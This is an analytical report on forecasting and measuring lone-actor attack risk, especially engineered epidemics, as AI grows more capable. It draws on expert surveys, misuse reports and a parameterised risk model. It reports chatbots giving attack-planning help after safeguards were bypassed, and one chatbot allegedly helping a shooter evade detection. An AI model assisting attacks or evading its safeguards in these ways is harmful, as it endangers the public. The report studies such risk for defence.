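*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk* also reports that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team on the virology test by April 2025, though the median respondent had expected AI to do so only after 2030. The institute's next survey is evidence that this did not raise the experts' estimate to 1.5%. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results of the Cambridge trial came out. By then o3 had been past the threshold for months, yet the median for 2028 was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader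 event (100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage).

The respondents were different people, and some may not have heard about o3's result. A conditional question may also lead forecasters to give one fact more weight than they would when considering it alongside everything else they know. If so, the fivefold rise partly reflects how the survey asked the question.

Forecasters in the second survey also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing that AI had not helped novices finish the laboratory work. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

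Such a small change makes sense if novices account for only part of the risk. Parry and colleagues also asked about a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. That fivefold improvement raised the median estimate of the risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. If the risk from novices rises in proportion to their success and the rest stays constant, novices account for about a third of the 0.3% baseline risk. This is only a rough guide because it treats the medians as one person's beliefs.

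The forum post *There is minimal quality data on expert concern* criticises the 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues because only 46 of about 1,500 invited experts completed it. The researchers had told people to expect five to 15 hours of work, and someone who already worries about engineered epidemics is more likely to give up that much time. The 22 superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their forecasting record, gave similar answers. This makes a large bias less likely, but the group is too small to rule it out.

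### Scoring the Lugar survey

Forecasts of attacks are easier to judge once their deadline has passed. In late 2004 and early 2005, US senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 security specialists. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports the answers of the 85 who replied.

| Attack | Median, 5 years | Mean, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Mean, 10 years |
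|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

The survey's best-known figure, a 50% likelihood of a CBRN attack within five years, is Lugar's inference, and none of the specialists gave it. He asked them about each of the four kinds of attack separately, and wrote that their answers suggested a combined risk "as high as 50%" over five years and up to 70% over ten. Righetti and CBS News both attribute the 50% figure to the specialists.

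His figures are close to what the medians give if the four risks are independent, which is 48% over five years (1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.75)) and 67% over ten. But Lugar warned that they are not independent. For someone who gave the median answer to all four questions, the combined five-year probability could range from 25%, if the other attacks happened only alongside a dirty bomb, to 60%, if no two ever happened in the same five years.

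The Brier score is a common way to score a forecast. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If none of the four attacks happened by 2010, the five-year medians score 0.01, 0.01, 0.0225 and 0.0625, an average of 0.026.

Whether any of them happened depends on the wording. In 2007, insurgents in Iraq set off bombs containing chlorine, killing dozens of people, most of them by the blast. If that counts as a major chemical attack with numerous deaths, the chemical forecast scores 0.72 and the average rises to 0.20, almost eight times as bad. The ten-year window has a similar problem. In 2013, a sarin attack at Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people, and the United States and other governments attributed it to the Syrian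 state. Lugar's summary refers to "some type of WMD attack", which would include Ghouta, but his question about chemical weapons covered only terrorist attacks.

Five years without an attack are only weak evidence against the survey's median estimates, although critics have treated the survey as a failed forecast. Arms Control Wonk (2009) remarked that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to be valid, and *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) puts the survey among the alarms that followed Aum Shinrikyo. If the risks are independent, the median estimates implied a 52% chance of no attack in five years. A sceptic who gave each type of attack a 1% chance would have put that figure at 96%, so the absence of attacks favours the sceptic by less than two to one. It is much stronger evidence against the nine specialists who put the chance of a nuclear attack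 within five years at 50% or more, and the four who were certain of one within ten years were wrong.

### Tiny probabilities and divided groups

Scoring forecasts is almost useless for very rare events. If one forecaster puts the yearly risk at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10,000, the first gives ten years without an event a 99.0% probability and the second gives it 99.9%. An assessor would need thousands of comparable questions to tell which forecaster is more accurate. Across 3,000 questions, the first would expect three events and the second 0.3. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-run questions, so there is little evidence that they can distinguish between risks this small. The difference can still change a decision, because the expected number of deaths is ten times higher under the first forecast.

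In the institute's 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, the median biological risk expert gave a 1% chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100, 100 times the median superforecaster's 0.01%, according to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Only seven of the original 14 experts completed the final survey, and eight of the 14 were graduate students.

The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. They gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for catastrophes from engineered pathogens, but their median forecast was zero biological weapons attacks killing at least 100,000 people by 2050. The superforecasters expected 0.15 such attacks by states and 0.038 by others. Williams suggests that one or both groups did not connect their overall estimates to specific causes, or that the experts had other causes in mind. The catastrophe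 questions also had a later deadline, which may explain part of the mismatch.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one considers, is a particular danger when that number is zero. Most forecasters in the tournament counted only past events that would have met the question's definition, which gave a base rate of zero for most questions about biological weapons. Multiplying zero by any effect of new technology still gives zero, so they had to add something instead, and they could not determine how much from the record. Surveys can also create anchors. Someone who has just written 0.3% as a baseline will probably adjust from it when asked about a new AI capability. IDEA's private first round prevents experts from anchoring on one another's numbers, but the feedback then gives them a new anchor. In the follow-up by Parry and colleagues, forecasts moved closer together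 after respondents had seen both the trial results and one another's answers, so some of that agreement may be imitation.

People can also agree on an answer without meaning the same thing by it. In Boddie's study, 51 of the 59 specialists said there is a "red line" for research on biological threats, but few defined it. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about whether attempted and suspected attacks belonged in the base rate.

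The median can also hide a split between two camps. If ten experts put a risk at 0.01% and eleven put it at 1%, the median is 1%. If one of the eleven changes sides, it falls to 0.01%. The mean would be about 0.5% either way, but it depends almost entirely on the high answers. Lugar's ten-year chemical question had a median of 15%, yet 14 people answered 5% or less and 14 answered 60% or more. Johns Hopkins APL (2024) quotes a similar objection to the nuclear answers, that most fell between 10% and 50% and that the top of that range would justify five times as much defensive spending as the bottom. An assessor should publish the individual answers, or at least the quartiles, and look for the assumption the camps disagree on.

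One way to find that assumption is to ask for a separate estimate of each step in the risk chain. Righetti did this with the eleven reviewers of his model, and SaferAI does it in its cyber models, partly by using language models as simulated experts. Two people with very different total risk estimates may agree about everything except the intent rate.

### Forecasts of AI and forecasts of attacks

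Forecasters have expected AI itself to progress much more slowly than it has. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. AI researchers also made large errors. In a December 2024 survey, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

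These forecasters underestimated what models can do but overestimated how quickly it would change what people do, so it would be a mistake to raise every forecast of attacks in proportion. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. In the Cambridge trial, they expected far more novices to succeed with AI than did. The median forecast was highest among virologists, at 40%, compared with 16% among superforecasters and an actual rate of 5.2%, though the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

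A forecast of attacks combines a judgement about how fast AI will progress with one about how much a more capable model would help an attacker. Suppose someone held the two median views in the 2025 survey: a 0.3% risk overall, and 1.5% if AI passed the virology test by early 2026. That person cannot have given the test result more than a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. If they gave it 10%, their estimate for a world without the result must have been about 0.17%. Once a model passes the test, their estimate becomes 1.5%. If that figure was right, underestimating AI progress would have made the original 0.3% five times too low. But the 1.5% depends on how much such a model would help an attacker, and the Cambridge trial suggests that experts overestimated this for novices.

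Todd's finding therefore matters most for forecasts that depend on when a capability arrives. After seeing the Cambridge results, Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Both figures could easily be too low if models continue to improve faster than forecasters expect. A record of underestimated benchmark scores does not show whether people have also misjudged the intent rate, which depends on how many people want to cause an epidemic.

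Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best AI systems equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions and cost far less than a team of superforecasters, but he lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. An AI forecaster could answer thousands of questions about short-run events that lead up to an attack, such as arrests or thefts from laboratories, and researchers could score those answers within months. When forecasting the epidemic itself, it would lack past outcomes to learn from, as human experts do.

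## What is seen when AI systems are in use

Records of how people use AI systems sometimes show a person asking for help with an attack and what that person did afterwards. They can be more direct evidence than expert forecasts, which depend partly on guesses about how many people want to carry out an attack. Police and prosecutors hold some of these records, and AI companies hold most of the rest. Outside testers provide a different kind of evidence by posing as attackers and seeing what help the systems give them.

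### Plots that involved a chatbot

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* in October 2026. The study examines twelve violent plots in Europe and North America in which the plotters used AI chatbots. It concentrates on operational use, meaning help with preparing or carrying out an attack, and leaves aside the widespread use of AI to make propaganda. ICCT also counts "at least eleven" plots since the start of 2025, so one of the twelve may be older.

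AI can play very different parts in such cases. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager whom they suspected of planning a school attack, and alleged that the teenager had used AI in the planning. They have not released details, so both the plan and AI's part in it remain allegations. The attacker who stabbed people at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 used ChatGPT to help with a manifesto, according to *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). A manifesto may inspire imitators, but it doesn't make a stabbing easier. An assessor estimating how much AI adds to an attack's chance of success should not count the two cases as the same kind of event.

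Twelve plots in about 22 months among roughly 1.1 billion people is a rate of 0.006 per million people a year. That is about a tenth of the crude American rate calculated earlier, which covered only Islamist attacks and plots. The rate may be low because few plotters use chatbots, or because few of the plotters who use them become known. The second explanation is more plausible, given how many people use chatbots for other purposes.

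The count also lacks a denominator, the number of all plots in the same places and years, with or without AI. Suppose there were 100 plots and 40% of adults used chatbots. About 40 of the plotters would have used one even if chatbots made no difference to their plans. Broekaret and Clarke, who study innovation by Islamic State, describe a theory that extremists usually adopt technologies that are cheap, simple and easy to obtain. Chatbots fit that description, so the number of plots involving them will probably rise whether or not they make attacks more likely to succeed. Comparing the success rates of plotters who did and didn't use AI would be more informative, though the two groups might also differ in age, patience or skill.

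Publicity probably inflates the share of known plots that involve AI, while lack of access to chatbot logs lowers it, and nobody knows which error is larger. Journalists can build a story around a chatbot log and prosecutors can quote from it, but few news reports would dwell on a suspect's use of a search engine. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, notes that the conversations are stored on companies' servers and that counter-terrorism authorities have no standard legal way to get them. If investigators never obtain the log, the plot is recorded as one without AI.

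Interviews can reveal AI use that police files miss. ICCT describes a Cambridge University project that interviewed militants from Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. The militants said they used chatbots a lot, including to make their explosive devices more powerful. We can learn little about lone actors from their answers because they belong to an organisation, and their belief that AI helped is weak evidence that it did.

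### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and attacked the local secondary school. Canadian authorities say she shot dead five students and a teacher there and wounded more than two dozen other people, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*. She then killed herself.

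ABC News' *Canadian school shooter explored violent fantasies with ChatGPT and got little pushback* (2026) reports that OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier because she had discussed gun violence and outlined an idea for bombing a shopping centre. Employees trained to look for security threats suggested reporting her to the Canadian police, but the company did not. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police.

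Most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from plaintiffs suing OpenAI, including survivors, relatives of victims and the government of British Columbia. An amended complaint filed in a US federal court in California on 8 December quotes some of her 29,000 messages. It alleges that she had acted out violent fantasies with ChatGPT since December 2024, often got an answer after an initial refusal, and carried on through a second account after OpenAI closed the first. It also alleges that the chatbot helped her avoid detection and helped with 3D-printing a firearm part, and that the fantasies fed her real-world fixations until she began to plan violence. The court has yet to test these claims.

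In its reply, as ABC News reports it, OpenAI gives only totals, counting more than 1,800 refusals by ChatGPT and 500 replies that encouraged the user to get professional help. The refusals equal about 6% of her messages, but that percentage doesn't show how often ChatGPT refused when it should have, which depends on how many messages called for a refusal. If 2,000 did, ChatGPT refused 90% of the time, and if 10,000 did, it refused 18% of the time. The plaintiffs chose which messages to quote, OpenAI chose which totals to publish, and both had an obvious interest in what they chose.

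According to the complaint, she asked ChatGPT how likely she was to commit murder, and wrote that she had a large collection of guns and plans for a mass-casualty event. The complaint also says ChatGPT replied that clinicians regard traits like hers as a sign of high risk. These warning signs look overwhelming in hindsight, but to judge how strong they were at the time, an assessor would need to know how many other users had written similar things and harmed nobody. OpenAI could perhaps estimate that number, but it has not been part of the public argument.

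None of this shows whether the attack would have happened without AI. Someone who already planned to attack a school and happened to talk to a chatbot every day could have left much the same chat log as someone whom the chatbot led to attack one. People carried out many school shootings before chatbots existed, and a shooting takes much less specialist knowledge than a biological attack. If ChatGPT made a difference, it may have done so mainly by strengthening her intent. Uplift trials measure ability, so they would miss that effect.

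The effect could also be far too small for any trial to detect and still matter. If chatbots led one user in 100 million to commit an attack each year, there would be 12 extra attacks a year among 1.2 billion users. Chatbots may also talk some people out of violence, but those cases would not lead to lawsuits, so a collection of lawsuits cannot show whether chatbots increase or reduce violence overall.

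It is also unclear whether OpenAI could have prevented the harm by telling the police. That depends on what officers would have found and what the law would have let them do. Telling the police might have prevented the harm even if ChatGPT had no influence on her, so the question is relevant to the value of monitoring. The risk that AI adds depends instead on what she would have done without the chatbot.

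### What companies report about misuse

AI companies also publish cases they find themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most involved spies, criminal groups or propaganda outfits, but Anthropic attributes one hacking campaign to a single French-speaking person with political motives.

In the spring of 2026, one person used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker had broken into at least 14. The attacker stole at least 12 gigabytes of data, including records of party donors and members, and built a search service that let anyone look up people linked to the targeted political movement. At least four of the break-ins used a software flaw that nobody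 had documented before, and Claude helped the attacker develop the exploit for it.

Anthropic says that campaigns like this would previously have needed a team. That is a judgement by experienced investigators, but it isn't based on a comparison group, and the report doesn't establish what the attacker could do before using Claude. Claude may mostly have sped up the work of someone who was already a strong programmer, or it may have given a weaker programmer an ability otherwise out of reach. The second possibility would matter more to a risk model because it would add one more capable attacker.

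The figure of 14 out of 42 is also not a success rate for lone hackers. Anthropic says it chose its cases as the "most notable and novel", and a person who attacked 42 organisations and got into none of them would be very unlikely to be included. Suppose 1,000 people try such a campaign, 990 of them achieve nothing, and the other ten each break into a third of their targets. A report on only those ten would be accurate in every detail and would still overstate the average success rate a hundredfold. The case does show that one person can now run a campaign on this scale, which is evidence that such misuse is plausible.

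Cases are hard to count because the number of accounts doesn't match the number of people. Van Rootselaar had two accounts. One account in Anthropic's report belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, and the French-speaking hacker used access stolen from paying customers. A person working alone may also be working for a state. Anthropic removed an account run by one Russian speaker in the Central African Republic, but concluded that the Russian state directed the propaganda operation behind it, so that person doesn't meet the definition of a lone actor.

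The same report contains five biological cases, which Anthropic believes are the first that any private company has published. All five involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm. In one, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on avian influenza with Claude. Anthropic's safeguards limited this person to its weakest models, and the company judged that Claude had mostly given clerical help with data analysis and study design. The cases are evidence that skilled people with laboratory access want to use AI for research that could be dangerous. None of the cases involves a lone actor trying to start an epidemic, so they can't be used to estimate how common that intent is.

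The absence of capable attackers from the report is only weak evidence that they are rare. Anthropic points out that users who talk openly about causing harm are often unsophisticated, while more capable ones make their requests look like ordinary science. Monitoring is therefore most likely to find people with the least chance of succeeding. An assessor who relies on these cases will underestimate both the number of would-be attackers and their average skill.

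Company figures also depend on how much of the misuse the company detects. In a separate analysis of hacking, Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated systems or its investigators found them. If those methods catch half of all such accounts, the true number is about 1,700, and if they catch one in ten, it is about 8,300. A rise in bans from one year to the next could mean more misuse or better detection.

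A company can monitor only its own service. One operator in Anthropic's biological cases sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. People can also download some models and run them on their own computers, where no company sees the conversation. As safeguards on the main services improve, more of the determined users may move to models that no one monitors. The companies would then record less misuse even if the total stayed the same.

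### The covert test of four chatbots

In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried to get attack plans from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Meyer reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that the GAO's investigators posed as ordinary users.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that all four chatbots it tested produced feasible attack plans, with targets, timing and methods, in less than 12 hours each. GAO randomly assigned the chatbots to two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electricity grid, and tested each chatbot once. The safeguards reacted in every case, by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. The investigators checked the plans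 through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan. The companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards, so the result applies to the services as they were last spring.

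A covert test measures whether someone with a given amount of skill and persistence can get help by asking for it. It establishes plausibility, in Goldstein and Sastry's terms. Four successes in four runs is a strong result for so small a test. If every run had the same chance of success, that chance could hardly be below about 47%, because a lower chance would produce four successes less than 5% of the time. The figure applies to people like GAO's investigators, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

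The test can't show how many people would attempt an attack or whether any would succeed. The investigators stopped once they had a plan, whereas an attacker would still have to obtain materials, make things work and avoid being reported by a relative. According to GAO, the plans contained nothing new, and the danger is that the chatbots put existing information together within hours instead of weeks or months. To measure the time saved, GAO would have needed a second team doing the same job with a search engine.

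Saving time could still raise the risk. Some plotters lose interest during weeks of research, and others give themselves away to family or friends. Suppose a plotter has a 5% chance each week of giving up or being noticed. About a third of plotters would give up or be noticed during eight weeks of planning, compared with fewer than one in a hundred if planning took a single day. The 5% figure is invented, and planning is seldom the longest part of a difficult attack, but the example shows how a chatbot could increase the number of attacks without providing any secret information.

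In a much larger test, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with governments and technology companies, sent more than 2,300 requests to 27 models. According to DW, the German broadcaster, 32% of the requests produced usable information, and Tech Against Terrorism itself refers to a third of the responses. ICCT gives the result as a third of the models, which is a much more reassuring claim because it would mean that two thirds of the models never helped. Tech Against Terrorism also found that openly available models whose safety controls had been removed complied with almost every request.

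The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN got a much higher figure when they tested ten chatbots in late 2025. The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Results varied widely between chatbots. Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged violence in 76%. The worst case matters more than the average because an attacker can choose the most helpful chatbot.

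The gap between 32% and 75% may come from the choice of models and questions, but it probably also reflects what the testers counted as help. One of the examples in the second study is a campus map, which can be useful to an attacker without adding to the counterfactual risk, because anyone can find one without AI.

### A detector among 1.2 billion users

Even companies that can read users' conversations would struggle to count would-be attackers directly, because such people are so rare. Suppose a service has 1.2 billion users, of whom 100 intend to carry out an attack this year. Its detector flags 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The company would then have flagged 99 would-be attackers and about 1.2 million other people. All of these rates are invented, and the detector is probably far better than any real one.

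The detector finds 99 of the 100 attackers. It also flags 0.1% of the other 1.2 billion users, or about 1.2 million people, so only about one in 12,000 flagged users is a would-be attacker. For half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent user in 12 million.

The flags are also a poor estimate of the intent rate. An assessor who counted every flag as a real attacker would put the rate at 1,000 per million users, when the true figure is 0.08. Subtracting the expected number of false flags doesn't solve the problem. Even if the company knew the 0.1% false-flag rate exactly, the number of false flags would vary by chance by about 1,100 from year to year, so the company couldn't distinguish a total that included the 99 real flags from one with no attackers.

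A second check improves matters a great deal, provided its mistakes have different causes from those of the first.

| Stage | Would-be attackers flagged | Other people flagged | Others for each attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 99 | 1,200,000 | 12,000 |
| Second check, equally accurate and independent | 98 | 1,200 | 12 |
| Second check that clears only 90% of the innocent | 98 | 120,000 | 1,200 |

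The last row is closer to what a company should expect. A human reviewer can mistake novelists, people who play violent role-playing games and teenagers with dark fantasies for real threats, just as a program can, because both read the same messages. Better results require information from outside the conversation, such as whether the person owns a gun or has made threats at school, which an AI company normally can't access.

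A large AI company could afford to review the 1.2 million flags. At ten minutes each, this would take 200,000 hours, or about 110 people working for a year. Deciding what to do about the people who remain after review is harder, and depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A message suggesting professional help does little damage if the user turns out to be a novelist, but sending police to 120,000 homes to find 98 attackers would do a lot.

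### Why tools for assessing a named person don't solve this

Police and psychologists have tools for judging whether a particular person is likely to turn to terrorism. The forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy developed a well-known one, the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18), which lists 18 indicators. Eight are warning behaviours that tend to appear close to an attack, such as telling other people about the plan, and ten are longer-standing characteristics, such as a personal grievance. A trained assessor looks for each one in interviews, records and reports from family and colleagues, then judges how urgently the case needs attention.

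Assessors use such a tool on named people whom somebody is already worried about, so dangerous people are far more common in the caseload than in the population. Suppose an assessor using the tool recognises 90% of dangerous people and clears 90% of the rest. In a police caseload of 200 people, ten of them dangerous, the assessor would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag 19. About one in three of those flagged would be dangerous, which is useful to a unit deciding whom to watch.

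If assessors reviewed the detector's 1.2 million flags with the same accuracy, they would identify 89 attackers and 120,000 other people, so only about one in 1,350 of those selected would be dangerous. At ten hours per assessment, the work would occupy around 6,700 people for a year. For most of the users, the company would have no interviews, no family to talk to and perhaps no real name.

TRAP-18 does not supply an intent rate either, because it only helps an assessor decide how worrying one person is. Researchers have tested it largely on known attackers and people already known to the authorities, so its accuracy among ordinary chatbot users is unknown.

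It could have been useful at a later stage in the Tumbler Ridge case. By the time OpenAI's employees suggested going to the police, they had narrowed their search from a vast number of users to one account, whose user had stated an idea for an attack. With a name, officers could have spoken to Van Rootselaar's family and school and looked for the other indicators.

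## A worked estimate of lone-actor epidemic risk

In a 2025 report for GovAI, which researches how to govern AI, Righetti combines these kinds of evidence into a single risk chain. He estimates how likely a lone or small actor is to deliberately cause an epidemic (at least 10,000 deaths) in a given year, and how much that chance would rise if AI systems could coach people through the work. His estimate is 0.15% a year without such AI, or one epidemic in about 670 years, and 1.05% with it, or one in about 95 years. The 90% credible intervals are wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI and 0.15% to 13% with it.

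The model multiplies six parameters:

people × laboratory success × operational success × intent rate × escalation × deaths.

The first five give the yearly risk of an epidemic, and the sixth converts that risk into a number of deaths. Righetti splits the population into people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else. He counts only those who could afford the equipment.

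| Central values without advanced AI | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Of those, would overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Releases that become epidemics | 20% | 20% | 20% |
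| Yearly risk of an epidemic | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

Of the biology PhDs, 30,000 could make the virus, and about 20,000 of those could also carry out an attack. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, that gives 0.006 releases a year, a fifth of which become epidemics. The annual risks from the three groups add up to 0.16%, close to the reported 0.15%. Biology PhDs are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model but account for about three quarters of the baseline risk.

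### How many people could make a virus

The number of people is the best-documented input. Righetti starts with American degree statistics, which show around 3,000 relevant doctorates and 435,000 science degrees a year. He multiplies these by the number of past graduating classes still of working age, with a discount for older training, then removes people without enough money and scales the result up to the whole world. This gives about 93,000 PhDs, which he raises to 150,000 after a comparison with a biosecurity consultancy's private work, which outsiders cannot check. Because PhDs account for most of the baseline risk, this adjustment raises the total risk from about 0.12% to 0.16%.

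The wealth filter is less certain than the degree counts. Expert estimates of the equipment's cost range from $10,000 to $100,000, and one reviewer of the model asked why an attacker couldn't take out a loan.

Laboratory success is much harder to estimate. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought a PhD biologist would struggle with a virus outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed using online resources. In a study by Rose and colleagues that he cites, twelve experts put the chance at 55–75% for highly skilled individuals and 0–5% for novices. The 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues implied about 11% for PhDs and 1% for science graduates. Righetti also tried error rates from surgery, flying and other skilled work, which gave 13% and 0.02%, but he treats these only as a rough check. He chose 20% and 1%, with ranges of 5–50% and 0.1–4%.

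### How long attackers keep trying

The 1% for science graduates depends on how long people persist. Someone who works on a virus for a year is far more likely to succeed than someone who gives up after six weeks, and most people give up. Righetti assumes that half of those still trying drop out each time the time spent doubles. Of the people who put in one month, about a third would reach three months, 16% would reach six and 8% would reach a year.

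The evidence comes from survey answers and public accounts of 13 plots involving unconventional weapons and 14 lone-actor plots, mostly with explosives. It could understate or overstate how long plotters persist. Many of the plots ended in arrests, and the plotters might otherwise have continued for longer. But people who lose interest after a few weeks rarely leave a record, so the sample overrepresents persistent plotters. As a check, Righetti compared his curve with how long people stick to diets and New Year's resolutions.

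The survey's median estimates of a science graduate's chance of success were 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Combining these estimates with the persistence curve gives the overall rate.

| Time before giving up | Share of attackers | Chance of success | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 68% | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13% |
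| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28% |
| A year or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56% |
| Total | 100% | – | About 1% |

More than half of the successes come from the 8% who last a year. This limits how much AI can raise the success rate by saving time. If AI let people do in three months what now takes a year, everyone who lasted three months would have a 7% chance of success, and the overall rate would rise only from 1% to about 2.2%. AI would have a much larger effect only if it gave people a good chance of success before most of them lost interest.

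### Practical obstacles

Operational success means obtaining materials from suppliers who may check their customers, setting up a working laboratory, staying unnoticed and releasing the virus, none of which a laboratory trial covers. Righetti draws on dissimilar sources for this parameter. If each of the four obstacles stops 30% of people, about 24% get past all of them. Individuals who sought biological agents obtained them in 21% of recorded cases. Two of 32 post-war plots against US presidents injured their target, and 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded. None of these closely resembles the task, and agreement between some of the figures is weak evidence that they are right.

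He also has to estimate this rate for people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, and they are probably more capable and determined than most. That is a good reason to go above 20%, but for people without a PhD the report uses 50% in the text, 26% in the detailed tables and 33% in the summary table. With 33%, the baseline becomes 0.17% and the AI scenario 1.4%. With 50%, they become 0.20% and 2.0%.

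The summary tables also mislabel this row as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", when the calculation uses it as the share who succeed. If the label were correct, 67% of capable PhDs would fail and 74% of capable graduates would succeed. The baseline would hardly change, at 0.18%, but the AI scenario would be about 2.7% instead of the reported 1.05%.

### Intent

Righetti bases the intent rate mainly on the reference classes described earlier, and gives the Williams survey little weight because some answers looked absurd, including two that implied one person in a thousand would try.

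His intent rate for biology PhDs is ten times his rate for science graduates. He argues that biologists are more aware that such an attack is possible and more likely to think they could do it. He points to Bruce Ivins, but one suspect is very little evidence for a factor of ten. Four of the model's reviewers thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, and two thought the opposite. If PhDs had the same intent rate as graduates, the baseline estimate would fall from 0.16% to about 0.05%, while the estimate with AI would fall only from 1.1% to 0.9%. AI would then appear to multiply the risk by 17 instead of seven.

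The main model's attempt rates are also hard to reconcile with its appendix. There, Righetti averages his reference classes and concludes that a person has about a one-in-a-billion chance of making a serious attempt each year, or 0.001 per million. The main model uses 0.03 per million for science graduates, 30 times as high, and 0.01 for everyone else. The assassination rate in his summary, which appears too high, may explain part of the gap.

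Using 0.001 for both groups without a PhD, and leaving the PhD rate unchanged, gives a baseline of 0.12% and an AI scenario of 0.28%. If the PhD rate also falls, to ten times the new rate for graduates, the baseline drops to 0.006%, or one epidemic in about 16,000 years, and the AI scenario drops to 0.05%.

The record of past plots is not enough to choose between these versions. The central values in the main model imply about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide, nearly all by people with almost no chance of success. The Maryland database lists 13 plots over 32 years, or 0.4 a year, in which individuals acted alone with biological agents other than toxins, and few if any of them were trying to start an epidemic. The main model can therefore be right only if most attempts never become public. That is possible, since a person who fails alone has no reason to tell anyone, but it is hard to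 test.

### From a release to an epidemic

Most viruses that someone might release would not cause an epidemic. Righetti estimates a 40% chance that any known design could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker would pick such a design, and an 80% chance that it would then spread. The product is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. Without the rounding, the baseline would be 0.13% and the AI scenario 0.9%.

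This parameter has the least public evidence. Righetti relied heavily on private conversations and withheld details that might help an attacker. Withholding them is sensible, but it leaves readers unable to judge the figure. The experts and superforecasters in the Williams survey split into two camps over whether a suitable design exists at all, so 20% may be a compromise between two incompatible views. Righetti also uses the same value for all three groups, whereas the typical reviewer thought a release by a PhD biologist would be more likely to spread than one by a novice.

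Righetti uses an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The history of natural epidemics supports an average of 1 million to 4.5 million, but only if that average includes the small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million people. Without those extreme cases, the average falls to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

### If AI becomes a laboratory coach

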